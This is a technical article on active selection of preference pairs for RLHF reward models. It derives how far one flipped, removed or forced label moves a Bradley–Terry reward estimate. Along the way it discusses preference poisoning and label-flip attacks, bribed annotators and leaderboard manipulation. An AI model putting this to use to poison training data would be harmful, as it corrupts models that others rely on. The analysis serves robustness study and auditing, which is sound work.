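# Near-tie comparisons, uncertainty-based selection and the influence of one flipped label

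## Preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model and active selection

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers of large language models train reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that adjusts the language model towards responses with high reward. People cannot rate every response generated during RLHF, so the reward model scores them instead, and its quality depends on the human judgements used to train it. Those judgements are mostly pairwise labels, for which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the usual reason for this format, that people find relative judgements easier to make than absolute ones and make them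 more reliably.

Labels cost money, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Schools face the same difficulty when teachers rank essays by comparing them two at a time, since a hundred essays make 4,950 pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies this method under the name comparative judgement. The standard remedy is active selection, in which an algorithm scores the unlabelled pairs and people judge only those with high scores. Many such algorithms favour the pairs for which the current model's predictions are least certain, and a common worry is that a single wrong label does the most damage on these pairs.

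### From a label to a likelihood

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the probability that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Fitting a separate strength to each item works for a fixed set of essays or chess players, but a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* therefore traces modern reward modelling to Bradley–Terry regression, a 1973 variant in which strength is a function of an item's features.

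The simplest such function is linear, and it is the working case for everything that follows. Each response has a fixed feature vector φ, and its reward is θ·φ, where θ holds the reward parameters. For a pair of responses, three quantities matter:

x = φ(first) − φ(second)

z = θ·x

p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the feature difference, z is the margin (the first response's reward minus the second's) and p is the predicted preference, the model's probability that the first response wins. A margin of 0 gives p = 0.5, a margin of 2.2 gives about 0.9, and a margin of 4.6 gives about 0.99. Predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

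Write y = 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

This is the log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is near zero when the model predicted the choice confidently, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Fitting the reward model means finding the θ that maximises the sum of these terms over all labelled pairs, often minus a penalty on large parameters. With a linear reward, this is ordinary logistic regression with x as the input (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025, *Reviving The Classics*).

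The gradient of one label's log-likelihood with respect to θ is

(y − p)x.

The gradient of a label's log-likelihood measures how strongly the label pushes the parameters θ, and in which direction. Its factor y − p is the difference between the annotator's choice and the model's prediction. At p = 0.9, a label that agrees with the model has weight 0.1, and one that contradicts it has weight 0.9 in the opposite direction. At an exact tie, either label has weight 0.5. At the fitted θ, the gradients of all the labels and any penalty sum to zero. Di, He and Gu (2024) start from the same condition in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, which studies a linear reward learned from labels that an adversary may have reversed.

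The Fisher information of one label is

p(1 − p)xxᵀ.

The Fisher information, p(1 − p)xxᵀ, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, and so how precisely the label determines θ. The scalar p(1 − p) is the outcome variance, the variance of a yes/no answer that is "yes" with probability p. It is largest at a tie, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how strong either of them is. Because of the matrix xxᵀ, a label provides information about θ only along the direction x, and for a given p, doubling the length of x quadruples that information.

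This expression does not contain the label y, so a team with a current estimate of θ can compute a pair's Fisher information before anyone has labelled it. This makes Fisher information useful for choosing which pairs to label.

The information matrix H is the sum of the contributions of all labelled pairs, plus any regularisation term. With many labels, its inverse H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the fitted parameters, so the margin variance of a pair, s = xᵀH⁻¹x, approximates the variance of the model's estimate of that pair's margin. It measures how poorly the labels so far determine θ along x. This differs from outcome variance, which measures how unpredictable an annotator's answer would be even if θ were known exactly. A pair can have high margin variance and very low outcome variance, or the reverse.

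### Applying the linear case to a neural network

Most neural reward models end in a linear layer, although neural reward models are not linear in any fixed set of features. Shen and colleagues treat the input to that layer as φ and its weights as θ. They score candidate pairs with these features, collect the labels, and then retrain all the layers together. The baseline reward models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also have a linear layer on top of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the paper's own selection method replaces that layer with an ensemble of small networks.

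The same algebra covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, derive the gradient and curvature for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Their results match the expressions above except for a scaling constant and an offset for the reference model.

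The last-layer treatment leaves out the effect of a new label on the earlier layers, and therefore on x itself. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method works because embeddings from large pretrained models are already close to linear features, and they warn that it depends on those embeddings being informative. A result for the linear case therefore applies to the last layer with the earlier layers frozen, and is a good guess that needs checking for a network retrained end to end.

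### Letting the model choose the pairs

Active selection runs in a loop. The team trains a model on the labels it has, scores a pool of unlabelled pairs, sends the highest-scoring pairs to annotators as a query batch, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. In the within-prompt experiments of Shen and colleagues, each round drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs, from which the selectors chose 125 to 1,000 for labelling.

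Asghari and colleagues report that their active selection method matched standard RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. However, the labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than from people. Active selection also accounts for only part of the gain, because the method updated the language model continually as labels arrived, and doing that with randomly chosen pairs already beat the standard procedure by a good deal. The possible reduction in labels is still a clear incentive, and other groups are building tools for active selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a modular pipeline for generating preference data in which a team can swap one selection rule for another.

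An entropy selector queries the pairs whose predicted probability p is closest to 1/2. The entropy of a yes/no outcome, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), peaks at 1/2, so ranking pairs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to a tie. The score depends only on p, not separately on the length or direction of x. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Shen and colleagues, this selector compared points of similar value along the contours of the reward function. In simulations of comparative judgement, Jayasinghe and colleagues found that a rule based on pairwise entropy recovered rankings best at low to moderate noise, but a rule that favours separation between the estimated abilities did better at the highest noise levels.

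An information-gain selector queries the pairs with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about θ. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region around θ. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which scores a pair by the mutual information between its unseen label and the parameters. This equals the entropy of the model's overall prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual plausible values of θ. The score is high when plausible values of θ give confident but conflicting predictions. If the uncertainty about θ is roughly Gaussian, its entropy depends on the determinant of its covariance, so BALD and D-optimal design use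 nearly the same criterion.

Suppose two pairs both have p = 0.5. For the first, every plausible θ gives 0.5. For the second, half the plausible values give 0.9 and half give 0.1. An entropy selector gives both pairs the maximum score of one bit, while BALD gives the first zero and the second about 0.53 bits. Asghari and colleagues illustrate the contrast with text. Their selector picks the pair with the greatest variance in predicted preference across an ensemble of 100 networks. For a prompt that asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where there is nothing to learn from the choice. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral."

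Houlsby and colleagues criticised pure entropy sampling in classification because it cannot separate uncertainty about the model from noise in the answers, and may keep querying points close to the decision boundary. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, which used other reward models as annotators, D-optimal design performed better than the entropy selector and varied less between runs. Zhao and Jun, by contrast, consider near ties informative to query because they are the most ambiguous. They argue that if the aim is only to predict the right winner for every pair, a pair needs more labels only while its confidence interval includes zero, regardless of the interval's width. They object that standard designs consider the width and ignore the interval's position.

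### The claim about flipped labels

The claim is that active selectors tend to choose the pairs where flipping one label changes the reward estimate most.

The intuition behind it is good. On a lopsided pair, with p close to 0 or 1, the existing labels already favour one answer and counteract a single contrary label, whereas on a near tie there is little to counteract it. Selectors also look for informative labels, and it seems natural that a label that is very informative when right would be equally misleading when wrong. Security researchers have worried about this for years. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, describes an attack on active learning that plants examples on the current decision boundary, where the learner will query them, and relies on somewhat noisy labels to mislead it. As a related precaution, Di and colleagues' estimator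 weights each comparison according to the model's uncertainty about it.

Labelers also make more mistakes on hard cases. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) distinguishes exposure, where an active learner collects more wrong labels, from location, where a wrong label does more harm because of where it falls. Uy, an independent researcher, compared the two on three tabular classification datasets, using logistic regression and up to 120 labels. With the overall share of wrong labels matched on average, errors clustered in difficult regions did not do detectably more harm than scattered errors on any dataset. On one dataset, of gamma-ray telescope records, they did less harm, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 15%. It is therefore not obvious that a wrong label does more harm on a hard case, although the study did not use preference data, used a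 separate model to decide which cases were difficult, and measured accuracy after many errors rather than the change caused by one.

A label's "influence" could mean a change in θ, in the predicted preference for the labelled pair or for other pairs, or in the order in which the model ranks responses. It could also mean the label's share of the total information. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures a label's influence by its effect on a validation set that the team selects, so changing that set can change which labels rank highest. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about BALD, that a selector that reduces uncertainty about parameters may do little to reduce uncertainty about predictions, and vice versa. In the gradient, reversing a label changes its contribution from (1 − p)x to −px, a difference of exactly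 x because p cancels. Yang and colleagues build their defence on the DPO version of this identity.

"Near tie" is also ambiguous. Zhao and Jun use it for a pair whose true rewards are close, so that annotators would split. A selector can't observe true rewards, so it can only identify pairs that are close under the model's current estimate. The two meanings agree only to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted preferences match the frequencies with which honest annotators choose. From here on, a near tie is a pair for which the model's p is close to 1/2, even if annotators would agree on it. For example, a linear reward model that starts from θ = 0 gives p = 1/2 to every pair in the pool, including pairs on which any two annotators would immediately agree.

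## Calculating how far one flipped label moves the reward estimate

Reversing a label changes its gradient by exactly x, but how far θ moves also depends on the other labels, whose gradients no longer cancel once θ leaves its fitted value. A team could find the distance by reversing the label, refitting the model and comparing the two estimates, but doing this for every label in a dataset of 100,000 would take 100,000 refits. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, approximates the distance using only the model the team has already fitted. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning, and their derivation applies to preference labels almost unchanged.

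### Deriving the influence function

At the fitted parameters θ̂, the gradients of all the labels and of the regularisation penalty R sum to zero:

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ − ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

Take one labelled pair, with feature difference x, label y and predicted preference p, and count its label 1 + ε times instead of once. The fit moves to a new value θ_ε, which satisfies

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ − ∇R(θ_ε) + ε(y − p)x = 0,

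where every predicted preference now comes from θ_ε.

If ε is small, θ_ε is close to θ̂, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives the combined value of the sum and the penalty term. They total zero at θ̂. Their derivative with respect to θ is −H, because the information matrix is the curvature of the fitted objective with its sign reversed, so at θ_ε they total about −H(θ_ε − θ̂). The remaining term already has a factor of ε, so taking p from θ̂ instead of θ_ε adds only an error of order ε². The condition becomes

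−H(θ_ε − θ̂) + ε(y − p)x ≈ 0,

and solving it gives

θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ ε(y − p)H⁻¹x.

The coefficient of ε, (y − p)H⁻¹x, is the label's influence on the parameters. It is the label's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the information matrix H. Koh and Liang describe this inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Suppose H is diagonal, and the labels so far provide an information of 100 about one parameter and 1 about another. A gradient of 1 in each parameter then gives an influence of 0.01 on the first and 1 on the second.

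The derivation needs a smooth objective with a single peak and an invertible H. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty meets these conditions. Without the penalty, H is not invertible if moving θ in some direction changes no labelled pair's predicted probability. This happens in leaderboards that rank chatbots by pairwise votes, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) handles this by fixing one model's score at zero. Koh and Liang's formulas also include a factor of 1/n because they average the loss over n training points instead of summing it.

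### Removing a label

Setting ε = −1 reduces the label's count from one to zero, so removal moves θ by about

−(y − p)H⁻¹x.

Pregibon published this approximation for logistic regression in 1981. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) uses it to find the votes whose removal would do most to change the order of two chatbots.

Deleting a label shifts θ more when the model gave that label a low probability. At p = 0.99, deleting a label of 1 moves θ by only 0.01 times H⁻¹x, while deleting a label of 0 moves it by 0.99 times H⁻¹x. Koh and Liang likewise conclude from their version of the formula that points with high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate the fitted parameters. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, also object that methods for scoring training points tend to pick out outliers. In their six-point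 toy example, though, the point with the most influence on the loss was classified correctly but lay far from the others. A point's influence can therefore depend as much on the length of x as on how improbable its label was.

If the model is calibrated, an unflipped label is 1 with probability p, and deleting it then moves θ by (1 − p) times H⁻¹x. The label is 0 with probability 1 − p, and deleting it then moves θ by p times H⁻¹x in the opposite direction. The average size of the shift is therefore 2p(1 − p) times the length of H⁻¹x, or 0.5 of that length at a tie, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99. By this measure, near ties are the most influential pairs for a given H⁻¹x. Popular influence methods estimate the effect of deleting a point, which may be one reason people expect near ties to be the most sensitive to a wrong label too. But p affects the shift from reversing a label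 differently from the shift from deleting one.

### Reversing a recorded label

Reversing a label from 1 to 0 amounts to deleting the 1 and then adding a 0 for the same pair. To first order, the two steps contribute

deleting the 1: −(1 − p)H⁻¹x

adding the 0: −pH⁻¹x

and their sum is −H⁻¹x. Reversing a 0 to a 1 gives +H⁻¹x. The predicted preference p determines how the total divides between the two steps, but it has no effect on the total. At a tie, each step contributes half. At p = 0.99, deleting the expected label contributes 1% and adding the unexpected one contributes 99%.

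The cancellation occurs in the gradients, which differ by x under the two labels, before H enters the calculation. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the equivalent result for DPO with log-linear policies. Their Theorem 3.1 states that flipping a label o, which is +1 or −1, changes the gradient of the loss by oβ times the feature difference, where β is DPO's temperature setting. Their proof uses the fact that σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. The model's confidences in the two labels always sum to one, so the total change in weight is the same for every θ, not just the fitted one.

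An appendix to the same paper extends the identity to reward modelling. For a linear reward, the gradient changes by o times the feature difference, which matches the result above apart from the sign convention. For any other differentiable reward model, the change is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. This is still exact, but it depends on the parameters, so in a neural network it changes during training. Yang, Xu and Lai also warn that the identity covers only the reward model. The language model is trained on that reward in a separate optimisation stage, and a given shift in θ may change its behaviour a lot or hardly at all.

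Experiments that compare flipping with removal are consistent with this, although they measure changes in rankings and predictions instead of θ. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used influence scores to choose which votes to alter on seven leaderboards, and counted how many alterations it took to change the top-ranked competitor. On three leaderboards, flipping took exactly half as many changes as removal: 46 against 92 for MT-Bench, 25 against 50 for Vision Arena, and 3 against 6 for a set of tennis results. The formulas give the same ratio for evenly matched competitors, since removing a label at p = 0.5 moves θ half as far as flipping it. On WebDev Arena, flipping took 12 changes and removal took 179. This gap could arise if most of the useful votes agreed with confident predictions, because removing such a vote moves θ very little.

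Classification results show a similar gap. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) looked for the smallest set of training points whose relabelling would change a logistic regression model's prediction for a test point. On training data without added noise, their method needed an average of 67 relabelled points for loan defaults, compared with 440 removals for the better of two removal methods. The figures were about 139 and 637 for movie reviews, and 49 and 412 for hate speech. These set sizes come from the influence approximation. When the team relabelled the points and retrained the model, the prediction changed for 72% to 87% of the sets, depending on the task. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but approximation error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

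### Forcing a label

Reversal assumes that an honest label exists and something flips it, such as a data-processing error that swaps the two responses. Many wrong labels arise differently. For example, a bribed annotator may always mark the second response as better, regardless of which one an honest annotator would choose. This sets the label to 0, which is sometimes what the honest label would have been.

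Let p* be the probability that an honest annotator chooses the first response. With probability p*, forcing a 0 replaces a 1 and moves θ by −H⁻¹x. Otherwise it changes nothing. The average shift, compared with an honest label, is therefore

−p*H⁻¹x.

Treating both labels as additions to the dataset gives the same answer. A forced 0 moves θ by −pH⁻¹x, while an honest label moves it on average by (p* − p)H⁻¹x, and subtracting the second from the first leaves −p*H⁻¹x. The model's prediction p cancels again, so the coefficient of H⁻¹x depends only on p*, the probability that an honest annotator gives the label 1.

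The table below gives the size of each shift as a multiple of the length of H⁻¹x. The rows for forced labels assume the model is calibrated, so p* = p.

| Operation | Shift in θ | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a label of 1 | −(1 − p)H⁻¹x | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Remove a label of 0 | +pH⁻¹x | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverse a label from 1 to 0 | −H⁻¹x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force a label to 0 (average) | −p*H⁻¹x | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
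| Force a label to 1 (average) | +(1 − p*)H⁻¹x | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

An attacker who can force one label and wants to move θ as far as possible has the least effect at a near tie, where an honest annotator would have entered the same label about half the time. On a lopsided pair, forcing the unpopular answer almost always changes the label. An annotator who always picks the first response does little harm on pairs where that response is plainly better, because an honest annotator would almost always have picked it too.

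If a careless annotator labels by tossing a coin, the label differs from the honest one half the time, whatever the value of p*. The average size of the shift is therefore half the length of H⁻¹x for both near ties and lopsided pairs. Annotators make more mistakes on hard pairs, which makes reversals more frequent there but doesn't increase the shift each one causes.

### Where the first-order result bends

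The change in the gradient is exact for a linear reward, so all of the error in −H⁻¹x comes from treating H as fixed. H can change because the dataset changes, or because θ changes and alters the values of p(1 − p).

Removing a label subtracts its Fisher information from the total, leaving H − p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Oyarhoseini and colleagues account for this with one step of Newton's method, which divides the first-order shift by 1 − h for a removed label and by 1 + h for an added one. For a removed label, h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x is its leverage, or its share of the fitted information. For an added label, h is the same expression computed before the label joins the data. The correction is negligible at a leverage of 0.01, but at 0.5 it doubles the shift from a removal.

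Flipping a label doesn't require this kind of correction. The Fisher information of a label does not depend on y, so H at θ̂ is the same before and after the flip, and one Newton step from θ̂ is exactly −H⁻¹x. The remaining error arises because H changes as θ moves away from θ̂.

Changing the label gradually from 1 to 0 shows how this error arises. The log-likelihood is linear in y, so the model can be fitted to a label of 0.7 as easily as to a label of 1. Koh and Liang's method similarly handles discrete changes by shifting weight smoothly from the old data point to the new one, so the label itself need not be continuous. At each value of y, the fitted θ moves at a rate of H⁻¹x per unit of y, with H computed at that fit. The exact shift from a flip is therefore −H⁻¹x averaged over all the fits between the two labels. If information increases along the way, θ moves less than the first-order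 result predicts, and if information decreases, it moves further.

The pair's own label also contributes to H. Let H₀ be the information matrix before the label arrived, and let s₀ = xᵀH₀⁻¹x be the pair's margin variance at that time. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a simple update, then gives

H⁻¹x = H₀⁻¹x / (1 + p(1 − p)s₀),

provided that the other labels' information stays the same. The denominator is largest at a tie. A label on a near tie adds more curvature to the fit than a label on a lopsided pair, and that extra curvature limits how far θ can move if someone reverses the label. The information that makes a near tie attractive to query thus slightly reduces its flip shift. With s₀ = 0.04, the denominator is 1.01 at a tie and about 1.0004 at p = 0.99, so the difference is trivial. With s₀ = 4, it is 2 at a tie and about 1.04 at p = 0.99.

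### The exact answer in one dimension

A model with a single unknown makes it possible to check all this without any approximation. Let the unknown be the margin z of one pair, and let a Gaussian prior with mean m and variance v represent everything that the other labels have contributed. Then v is the pair's margin variance before anyone labels it. After a label y, the best estimate of z is the peak of the posterior, where the pull of the label balances the pull of the prior:

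(z − m)/v = y − σ(z), or z = m + v(y − σ(z)).

This equation has exactly one solution for each label, and a few rounds of trial and error will find it. The flip shift is the difference between the solutions for y = 1 and y = 0.

| Prior variance v | Prior margin m | Estimate if y = 1 | Estimate if y = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (p = 0.50) | 1.043 | −1.043 | 2.085 |
| 4 | 4.6 (p = 0.99) | 4.638 | 1.395 | 3.244 |
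| 0.25 | 0 (p = 0.50) | 0.118 | −0.118 | 0.235 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 (p = 0.99) | 4.602 | 4.353 | 0.249 |

Reversing the label moves the estimate 56% further for the lopsided pair than for the tie when the prior variance is 4, but only 6% further when it is 0.25. For the lopsided pair, nearly all of this movement comes from the unexpected label. With the larger variance, the expected label raises the margin by 0.04 and the unexpected one lowers it by 3.21. For the tie, either label moves the margin by 1.04.

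With v = 4 and a starting label of 1, the first-order flip shift is 2.26 for the tie, which is 8% too large, and 3.85 for the lopsided pair, which is 19% too large. The lopsided pair's shift is overestimated because p(1 − p) rises from 0.009 to 0.159 as the estimate falls from 4.64 to 1.39. Starting from a label of 0 gives 2.44 for the same pair, which is 25% too small. With v = 0.25 and a starting label of 1, the first-order shifts match the exact gaps to three decimal places.

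The ordering in the table does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p₁ and p₀ be the pair's predicted preferences after a label of 1 and after a label of 0. Subtracting the two solutions gives

gap = v(1 − (p₁ − p₀)).

The gap cannot exceed v, and it falls further below v the more the label changes the predicted preference. A given gap in margin changes the predicted preference most when it is centred on zero, where σ is steepest. The gap is therefore smallest when the prior margin is zero and widens steadily towards v as the prior margin moves away from zero in either direction.

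By the same equation, the flip moves the parameters more on the lopsided pair but changes the prediction more at the tie. With v = 4, the predicted preference changes by 0.48 at the tie and by 0.19 on the lopsided pair. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) shows a related result, that a new comparison leaves the scores unchanged only if it exactly equals the value they predict. A yes/no label cannot equal a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so every new label moves the estimate at least a little, even one with a predicted probability of 99%.

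The timing of the margin variance measurement matters. The table holds the variance equal before the label arrives, which is when a selector chooses a pair. An auditor of a finished dataset would compute it from an H that already includes the label, and the order of the pairs by size of shift can then reverse if the variance is high. For example, suppose two pairs are labelled 1 and each has a margin variance of 2 after fitting. Reversing the label moves the margin by 2.35 if the fitted p is 0.5, because p moves away from the tie and information falls. It moves the margin by only 1.93 if the fitted p is 0.99. At a variance of 0.235, both shifts round to 0.235, so the timing matters only for labels that carry a large share of the information about their own pair.

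With many features, a flip moves θ by (1 − (p₁ − p₀))H₀⁻¹x, as long as the rest of the objective is close to quadratic over that distance. The factor in front is again smallest at a tie, but the length of H₀⁻¹x can differ between pairs with the same margin variance. The earlier model has an information of 1 about one parameter and 100 about another. A pair that differs by 1 in the first parameter's feature and a pair that differs by 10 in the second's both have a margin variance of 1, but H₀⁻¹x has length 1 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second.

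This difference comes from the units of θ and does not depend on p. Measuring the shift in standard errors removes it, because H₀⁻¹x then has length √s₀ for every pair. On that scale, if two pairs have the same margin variance before labelling, their flip shifts differ only in the factor 1 − (p₁ − p₀). A near tie therefore has no larger a flip shift than a lopsided pair, and when the variance is high its shift is clearly smaller.

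## Choosing the measure of influence

A team uses a reward model's scores and the choices that follow from them, not θ directly, so the length of the flip shift may not be what the team cares about. Near ties are the most influential pairs if influence means a change in predicted preference, a reversed ranking, or the expected change from a label not yet seen, calculated from the model's own predicted probabilities, but not if it means the shift in parameters or in margin.

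### Parameters and margins

To first order, reversing a label from 1 to 0 moves θ by −H⁻¹x, whatever the value of p. The size of that shift depends on the units of the features. If a team measures response length in hundreds of words instead of words, the coefficient on length and any shift in it become 100 times larger, but every prediction stays the same. A change of units can therefore change which labels move θ furthest.

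The shift in the pair's own margin doesn't have this problem. It is the product of x and the parameter shift, and equals −xᵀH⁻¹x, or −s, where s is the pair's margin variance. A flip therefore moves a pair's margin by about its margin variance, which can be large for both near ties and lopsided pairs. In the exact example with one unknown and a prior variance of 4, the flip moves the margin by 2.09 at the tie and by 3.24 on the lopsided pair.

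### Predicted preferences

The slope of σ at z is p(1 − p), so a small change in margin changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and a flip changes the pair's own predicted preference by about

p(1 − p)s.

This is the pair's leverage, so the labels with the largest share of the fitted information also change the prediction for their own pair the most when reversed. For a given margin variance, the change is about 25 times larger at a tie than at p = 0.99.

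Converting the exact example to probabilities gives the same order but a smaller ratio. At the tie, a label of 1 leaves p at 0.74 and a label of 0 leaves it at 0.26, a difference of 0.48. For the lopsided pair, the two labels leave p at 0.99 and 0.80, a difference of 0.19. The ratio is only 2.5 because, with a prior variance of 4, the unexpected label moves the lopsided pair off the flat part of the curve. With a prior variance of 0.25, the differences are 0.059 and 0.003, and the ratio is about 21.

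Even here, the result depends on measuring influence as a difference between probabilities. On the lopsided pair, the flip raises the predicted chance of an upset from about 1% to 20%, a twentyfold increase. At the tie, the predicted chance that the second response wins rises from 26% to 74%, less than a threefold increase. A team that uses the reward model to estimate how often a rare bad response will beat a good one might care more about the first change.

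### Reversed rankings

A flip reverses the ranking of a pair if the margin is positive after one label and negative after the other. In the example with one unknown, there is an exact condition for this. The estimate solves z = m + v(y − σ(z)), and σ(0) is 1/2, so a label of 1 leaves the margin positive only if m > −v/2, and a label of 0 leaves it negative only if m < v/2. The label therefore decides the ranking when

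|m| < v/2.

With v = 4, this covers prior margins between −2 and 2, or values of p between 0.12 and 0.88. The tie reverses, but the lopsided pair, with its margin of 4.6, would reverse only if the prior variance were above 9.2. With v = 0.25, only pairs with p between 0.47 and 0.53 reverse.

This is the best case for the claim about near ties, since a flip on a pair outside the range cannot reverse that pair's ranking. But the rankings that are easiest to reverse may also matter least, because preferring the wrong response does almost no harm if the two really are almost equally good. The harm is greater if the model scores two responses almost equally but annotators would clearly prefer one.

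### The average over predicted outcomes

The fifth measure is the expected size of the shift from a label that has not been collected yet. A new label shifts θ by about (y − p)H⁻¹x, where H includes the new label's information. Averaged over the model's own prediction of y, the size of this shift is 2p(1 − p) times the length of H⁻¹x, the same expression as for deleting an honest label. In the exact example with v = 4, the average shift in margin is 1.04 at the tie and 0.07 on the lopsided pair. The unexpected label would shift the lopsided pair's margin by 3.21, but the model gives that label a probability of only 1%.

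That weight is appropriate for an honest label if the model is calibrated. It is wrong for a flipped label, because a swapped column or a bribed annotator can produce the unexpected answer far more than 1% of the time. The measure resembles the scores of information-gain selectors because it describes how much a team can expect to learn from a pair.

This expression is also useful for auditing. Two honest annotators who judge the same pair independently disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and when they disagree, using the second annotator's label instead of the first's amounts to one flip. The expression therefore gives, to first order, the average change in θ if a second honest annotator had labelled the pair instead of the first. The reward estimate depends most on the choice of annotator when the pair is a near tie.

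The table gives all five measures for the example with a prior variance of 4. With one unknown, the parameter and the margin are the same number.

| Measure | Tie (p = 0.50) | Lopsided pair (p = 0.99) | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in parameters | 2.09 | 3.24 | Lopsided pair |
| Shift in the pair's margin | 2.09 | 3.24 | Lopsided pair |
| Shift in predicted preference | 0.48 | 0.19 | Tie |
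| Reversal of the ranking | Yes | No | Tie |
| Average shift from a new honest label | 1.04 | 0.07 | Tie |

### Close comparisons and close decisions

Except for the shift in parameters, these metrics measure a label's effect on its own pair, but the decision that matters usually concerns a different pair. A reward model scores responses that no annotator has judged, and a leaderboard's first place depends on votes between many other models.

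Let x′ and z′ be the feature difference and margin of the pair to be ranked. Reversing a label on x from 1 to 0 moves z′ by about −x′ᵀH⁻¹x and the predicted preference p′ by p′(1 − p′) times that amount. The factor p′(1 − p′) is the outcome variance of the pair to be ranked, and the labelled pair's own p enters only through H. It therefore helps to distinguish a close comparison, in which the labelled pair has p near 1/2, from a close decision, in which the pair to be ranked has a margin near zero.

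For example, suppose models A and B have each played a weak model C 1,000 times and won 990 times. They have also played each other 100 times and won 50 each, so their scores are equal. Flipping one of A's wins over C puts A behind B by about 0.017, while flipping one of A's wins over B puts it behind by about 0.033. The second shift is twice as large because a flip against B lowers A's score and raises B's, while a flip against C affects B's score only indirectly. The factor of two comes from the direction of x, not from how close the contest was.

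Flipping A's win over C lowers A's predicted chance of beating C by only 0.06 percentage points, but it lowers A's predicted chance of beating B by 0.4 points, about seven times as much. An auditor who measured each label by the change in its own pair's prediction would rank this label near the bottom, even though flipping it made A lose its share of first place.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the effect of one flip. To first order, the shift in z′ cannot exceed √(s·s′), where s is the margin variance of the flipped pair and s′ is that of the pair in the decision. Dividing this bound by √s′, the standard error of z′, shows that a flip can reverse a decision only if the decision's margin is less than √s standard errors from zero. If the flipped pair has a margin variance of 0.01, the decision must lie within a tenth of a standard error of a tie. In a large dataset, flipping a single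 label can therefore reverse only very close decisions, but the flipped pair can have any value of p.

The predicted probability is an imperfect guide to which decisions are close in this sense, because s′ also matters. Yang and colleagues measured influence by the change in a test point's predicted probability. On some datasets, they found that the number of relabelled points needed to reverse a prediction closely tracked the predicted probability's distance from 0.5. On the hate speech data, however, relabelling a few points could reverse some confident predictions. In a separate demonstration, they deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 training examples. The model then classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and the method traced the error to a single mislabelled training example, "TRUTH NO LIE."

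### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known example of a close decision comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The platform turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that it still did so after it was renamed LMArena. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

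The dataset had 57,477 votes, which make about 1.65 billion possible pairs of votes, so refitting the scores without each pair in turn was impractical. The method instead works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes, counting a tied vote as one win and one loss and giving every other vote double weight.
2. Choose one model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the two whose scores are closest. For first place, this means starting with the leader and the runner-up.
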